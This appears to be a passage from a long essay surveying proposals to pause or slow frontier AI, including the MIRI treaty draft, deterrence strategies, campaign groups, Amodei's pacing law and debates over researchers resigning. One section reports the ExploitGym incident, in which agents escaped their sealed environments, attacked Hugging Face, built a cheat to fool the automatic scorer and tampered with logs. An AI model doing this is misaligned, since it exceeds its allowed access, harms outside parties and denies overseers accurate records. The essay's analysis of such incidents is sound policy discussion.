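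Members would start with sanctions and visa bans against a country that broke the rules or never joined. They could go on to sabotage its computers, seize its chips and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters or destroy them. The paper cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, and concedes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb anyway. A nuclear treaty can survive four such failures, but this agreement could not survive any if MIRI is right about superintelligence. Even so, an agreement that failed after twenty years would have given alignment researchers that time to work. The agreement would also leave less of a compute overhang than a simple cap on training, because the council could limit how many chips factories made.

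The largest obstacle is that governments are unwilling to stop. The authors write that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They also argue that governments don't need to believe the book to agree to a halt, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be reason enough.

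Katja Grace's game from 2022 helps test that. With her original payoffs, two countries that both saw a 10% risk would still race. But if each counts extinction as a loss more than eight times as large as what it could win from its rival, which is a reasonable assumption, each does best to hold off if the other does, and to build if it thinks the other is building. So at 10% both sides benefit from a treaty only if each can check that the other is keeping it, which is why so much of the draft is about inspection.

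The authors don't expect countries to sign the full agreement at once, so they sketch a series of steps: a joint American and Chinese declaration, then hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and only then tested inspections and binding limits. Countries might lift the limits, perhaps after decades, once alignment researchers had been solving alignment problems reliably for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

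Delay makes such a treaty harder to enforce. The treaty's drafters believed it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025, partly because that year's models were not very dangerous to run. Once a model can do catastrophic harm without further training, inspectors have to control what people use it for, which is far more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training a new one. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that by spring 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state. Existing models may not yet be capable of catastrophic harm, but a treaty written now would probably need stricter rules on their use.

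### Winning the race, or threatening whoever is winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected no such treaty in time. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, he argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that it would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the American government to run a secret project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, and to keep its methods from China. He thought a lead of a year or two would let the project slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment, and that the United States could then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own. The main objection is that an open bid for dominance gives China a strong reason to race or to attack the project, which would use up the time the plan sets aside for safety.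 The lead may also be hard to keep, because rivals can build on openly released models without stealing anything. Aschenbrenner predicted that such models would fade away, but a two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness* on the EA Forum rated that prediction clearly wrong and three of his other major predictions on track.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, also thought that a project like Aschenbrenner's would provoke China. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed deterrence instead. If one country seemed about to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. The three called this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",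 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the situation fairly well. Governments could rely on it without trusting one another. But while everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, there is no agreement on how much AI progress counts as a bid for dominance. A government might strike too late, or strike a harmless project and start a war. MIRI's draft also ends in the threat of force, but it first sets explicit limits and gives each country inspectors to check that the others keep to them.

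In November 2026 Hendrycks went further and called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but after years of obstruction by the companies he now wanted "a more blunt intervention". Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models and train narrow ones, such as DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold. They would use the pause to make their models more secure and reliable.

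Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and sat on the same panel, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would watch large data centres and some thousands of specialists, so most people would notice very little. Hodak's description would become accurate if algorithms kept improving until home computers were dangerous, though MIRI's researchers themselves say that monitoring home computers would be wrong. The surveillance objection therefore depends on whether the ban on research would stop algorithms improving, and that ban would itself restrict freedom.

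### The campaigns and the 2025 statement

By 2025, the groups campaigning for some kind of stop differed in their demands and methods. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general models until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Its members hold lawful protests and write to politicians. StopAI, a smaller group near San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

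ControlAI, based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and lobbies legislators directly. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Backing such rules commits them to much less than a ban, but the campaign had won more visible support from lawmakers than the protests had. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), urged governments not to wait for another warning shot, in effect rejecting the conditional pause.

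The broadest appeal was the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supported it. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, it set no end date. A system that scientists considered safe would remain illegal if the public didn't want it. The statement was too short to explain how anyone would measure either condition or how governments would enforce the ban.

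Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it. Bengio had also signed the 2023 letter, and that year he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. He still supported building AI, however, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop an AI that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

Hinton changed his position more. He left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger, but he had not signed the letter because he thought China would carry on if Americans stopped. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and, in April 2024, that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. By October 2025 he was willing to ask for a prohibition, although the US and China were still rivals.

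## 2026: AI companies back a slowdown and the dispute turns to stopping alone

Until 2026, calls to slow down came mostly from people outside the leading AI companies. That year, many of the companies' own scientists and executives joined in. Two things changed their minds. AI systems were doing more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Then, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to.

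### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit security holes in real software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. About 1,200 of them got onto an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

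The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and the company gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

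The agents' aim was modest. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working out how to make the automatic scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs.

The agents broke into an unrelated company to score well on a test, so they didn't need a grand goal, such as getting rid of people, to become dangerous. The attack did little damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that equally misaligned agents with more ability could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

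### The companies ask for a slower pace

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said competition kept each company and country from slowing down by itself, and asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world slow frontier AI on purpose. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

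The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. This is close to the "off-switch" that MIRI had requested in 2024 as a smaller step towards a halt. The limited request probably helps explain why so many people in the industry could sign, since somebody who hoped to race until the last moment would also want an off-switch.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as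 far as these could be verified.

Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two before they reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

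This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, and Nora Belrose made a similar one in the 2023 debate. It is a weaker answer to people who wanted to give governments more time. Nobody needs a powerful model to start building the monitoring tools he and his colleagues requested in July 2026, and three more years of work on them would have been useful by then.

Leaders at other companies also moved towards backing a slowdown. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council, and Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, describes the speech as very similar to Bengio's own call for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has publicly supported having the ability to slow down, according to a Google researcher's comment under *Pacing the Frontier*. Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk both signed the statement.

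### How much time Amodei's proposals would buy

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and create a power to hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. States could pass stricter laws of their own.

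For the speed limit, he suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before using a significantly better model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version immediately. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

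Amodei continued to call stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. The worry about authoritarian states is a good reason not to stop alone, but it is a much weaker argument against a halt that China joins and inspectors can check. The benefits are a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay. So his case against an international pause depends mostly on his confidence that developers can make AI safe in the time they have.

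The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time the waiting periods would give them. It simulated a loop in which AI systems speed up research and faster research produces better AI systems. During a waiting period, staff continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Suppose a new model would make researchers 4 times as productive and its predecessor makes them 3.5 times as productive. Work that would take 12 months without AI takes 3 months with the new model and about 3.4 with the old one, or about two weeks longer. Each delayed improvement also delays the ones after it, so small delays add up over many rounds.

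*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for the full automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
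|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

These are middle values from very wide ranges. AI research has not yet been fully automated, so the modellers had to judge how much it would speed up as AI improved. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But a 60-day wait would give Amodei the year or two he had hoped for in September only if the estimates were about three to six times too low. A much longer wait might give him that time, and his proposal allows for one.

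In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI.

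Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was less polite, comparing the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The AI Futures Project welcomed the waiting period but wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland and his colleagues believe that reducing the risk to a very small level will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so an American slowdown can't provide enough time unless China slows down too. They would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

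They also prefer rules that limit how much compute companies use for AI research over rules that block models with inadequate safeguards. The second kind requires someone to judge the safeguards, and they think the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about whether those are good enough. A compute limit is cruder, but officials can apply it without knowing whether a model is safe.

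### Resignations and the call to leave

In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon called their safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

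Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". More than two months later, in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing it could build AI safely. A company without a plan can still reasonably believe that it will find one, but it is hard to say what evidence would change Amodei's mind if Hubinger's admission did not.

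Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. His move suggests one answer to the fear that careful people lose all influence when they leave, since embedded evaluators need staff who know how the companies work.

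In October Bengio asked everyone at the frontier companies who truly prioritised safety to leave. He acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes came second to making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that America must get to self-improving AI before China, because he thought neither country was prepared to build it safely. People who left could go to his nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

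### Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness

Scott Alexander thought this kind of advice was becoming too popular. In his essay *Against SURA*, he called it "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the idea that safety-minded employees should quit, safety-minded companies should stop, and a safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out Alexander's case and then attacks it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

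Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it will probably fail, and that much of humanity's chance therefore comes from "Plan C", his name for everything else. Under Plan C, the most safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can, pause together when AI is about to become extremely dangerous, use their lead to work on alignment, and release the result just before the others catch up. This requires careful people at the leading companies. He argues that if they all leave to make a global halt slightly more likely, they ruin the plan that humanity will probably have to rely on. He also suspects that their leaving would make a halt less likely.

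Some invented numbers help here. Let *a* be the chance of a global halt, *H* the chance that humanity survives with one, and *F* the chance that it survives without one. Then:

Survival chance = *a* × *H* + (1 − *a*) × *F*

Suppose *a* is 0.10, *H* is 0.90, and a group of careful researchers quits in public. This raises *a* by 0.05 but lowers *F* by 0.03, because the companies they leave become less careful.

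| Chance of survival without a halt (*F*) | Survival chance if they stay | Survival chance if they quit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5400 | 0.5345 | −0.0055 |
| 0.10 | 0.1800 | 0.1945 | +0.0145 |

With these numbers, quitting helps if *F* is below 0.39 and hurts if it is above. So two people can agree about politics and about what a resignation would achieve, but give opposite advice because one is more hopeful about alignment without a halt. Yudkowsky would put *F* close to zero, while Amodei evidently puts it much higher.

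Mowshowitz agrees that it makes sense to prepare for both plans, and is unsure how hard alignment would be under Plan C. He mainly disagrees about the assumed damage. He expects a reasonable amount of quitting and protest to help a global halt, and thinks it might well help Plan C too. If resignations frighten the remaining companies into more caution, *F* goes up and the trade-off disappears. Coxon's departure gives this some support, since it prompted Hubinger's admission and Benton's essay within days, but nobody has shown that it made any company safer. Mowshowitz also thinks that helping to build something that might kill everyone is close to plainly wrong, and someone who firmly holds that view won't decide by calculating the trade-off.

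Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) writes that the plan is functionally the same as the cruder demand that America race to dominate the world. In both cases, people who think they are the good guys speed up so that the bad guys can't catch them. He wants a rule that would still work if everyone followed it, but Plan C gives every company that trusts itself a reason to race. In the formula, *F* falls each time another company adopts the plan, so a company that treats its rivals' speed as fixed will overestimate how much its own lead helps.

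Alexander answered that his first choice was still a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepted that those companies might fail to agree, which is a large concession because without the agreement Plan C becomes an ordinary race.

Irving replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral stop. In Irving's version, one frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research, or at least its largest training runs. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves the affected staff to alignment and products, and invites others to follow. If they don't, it starts training again.

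This would give up much less than a permanent exit. If it lowered *F* by only 0.01 and still raised the chance of a halt by 0.05, it would raise the chance of survival by 0.0115 even for somebody who puts *F* at 0.50. But rivals might wait out a pause they knew would end. If it raised the chance of a halt by only 0.02, the chance of survival would fall by 0.0008. No frontier company has tried it. Anthropic's six-week delay came closest, but the company continued its capability research and didn't present the delay as an offer to its rivals.

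### How governments responded

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The states have led AI regulation in the United States so far, but Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift. The Trump administration has moved towards parts of Amodei's plan. Its White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps that Amodei considers similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, one of the early measures that MIRI's treaty drafters wanted before any binding limits. But in October Bengio doubted that governments would regulate enough in time, even though the companies were asking them to.
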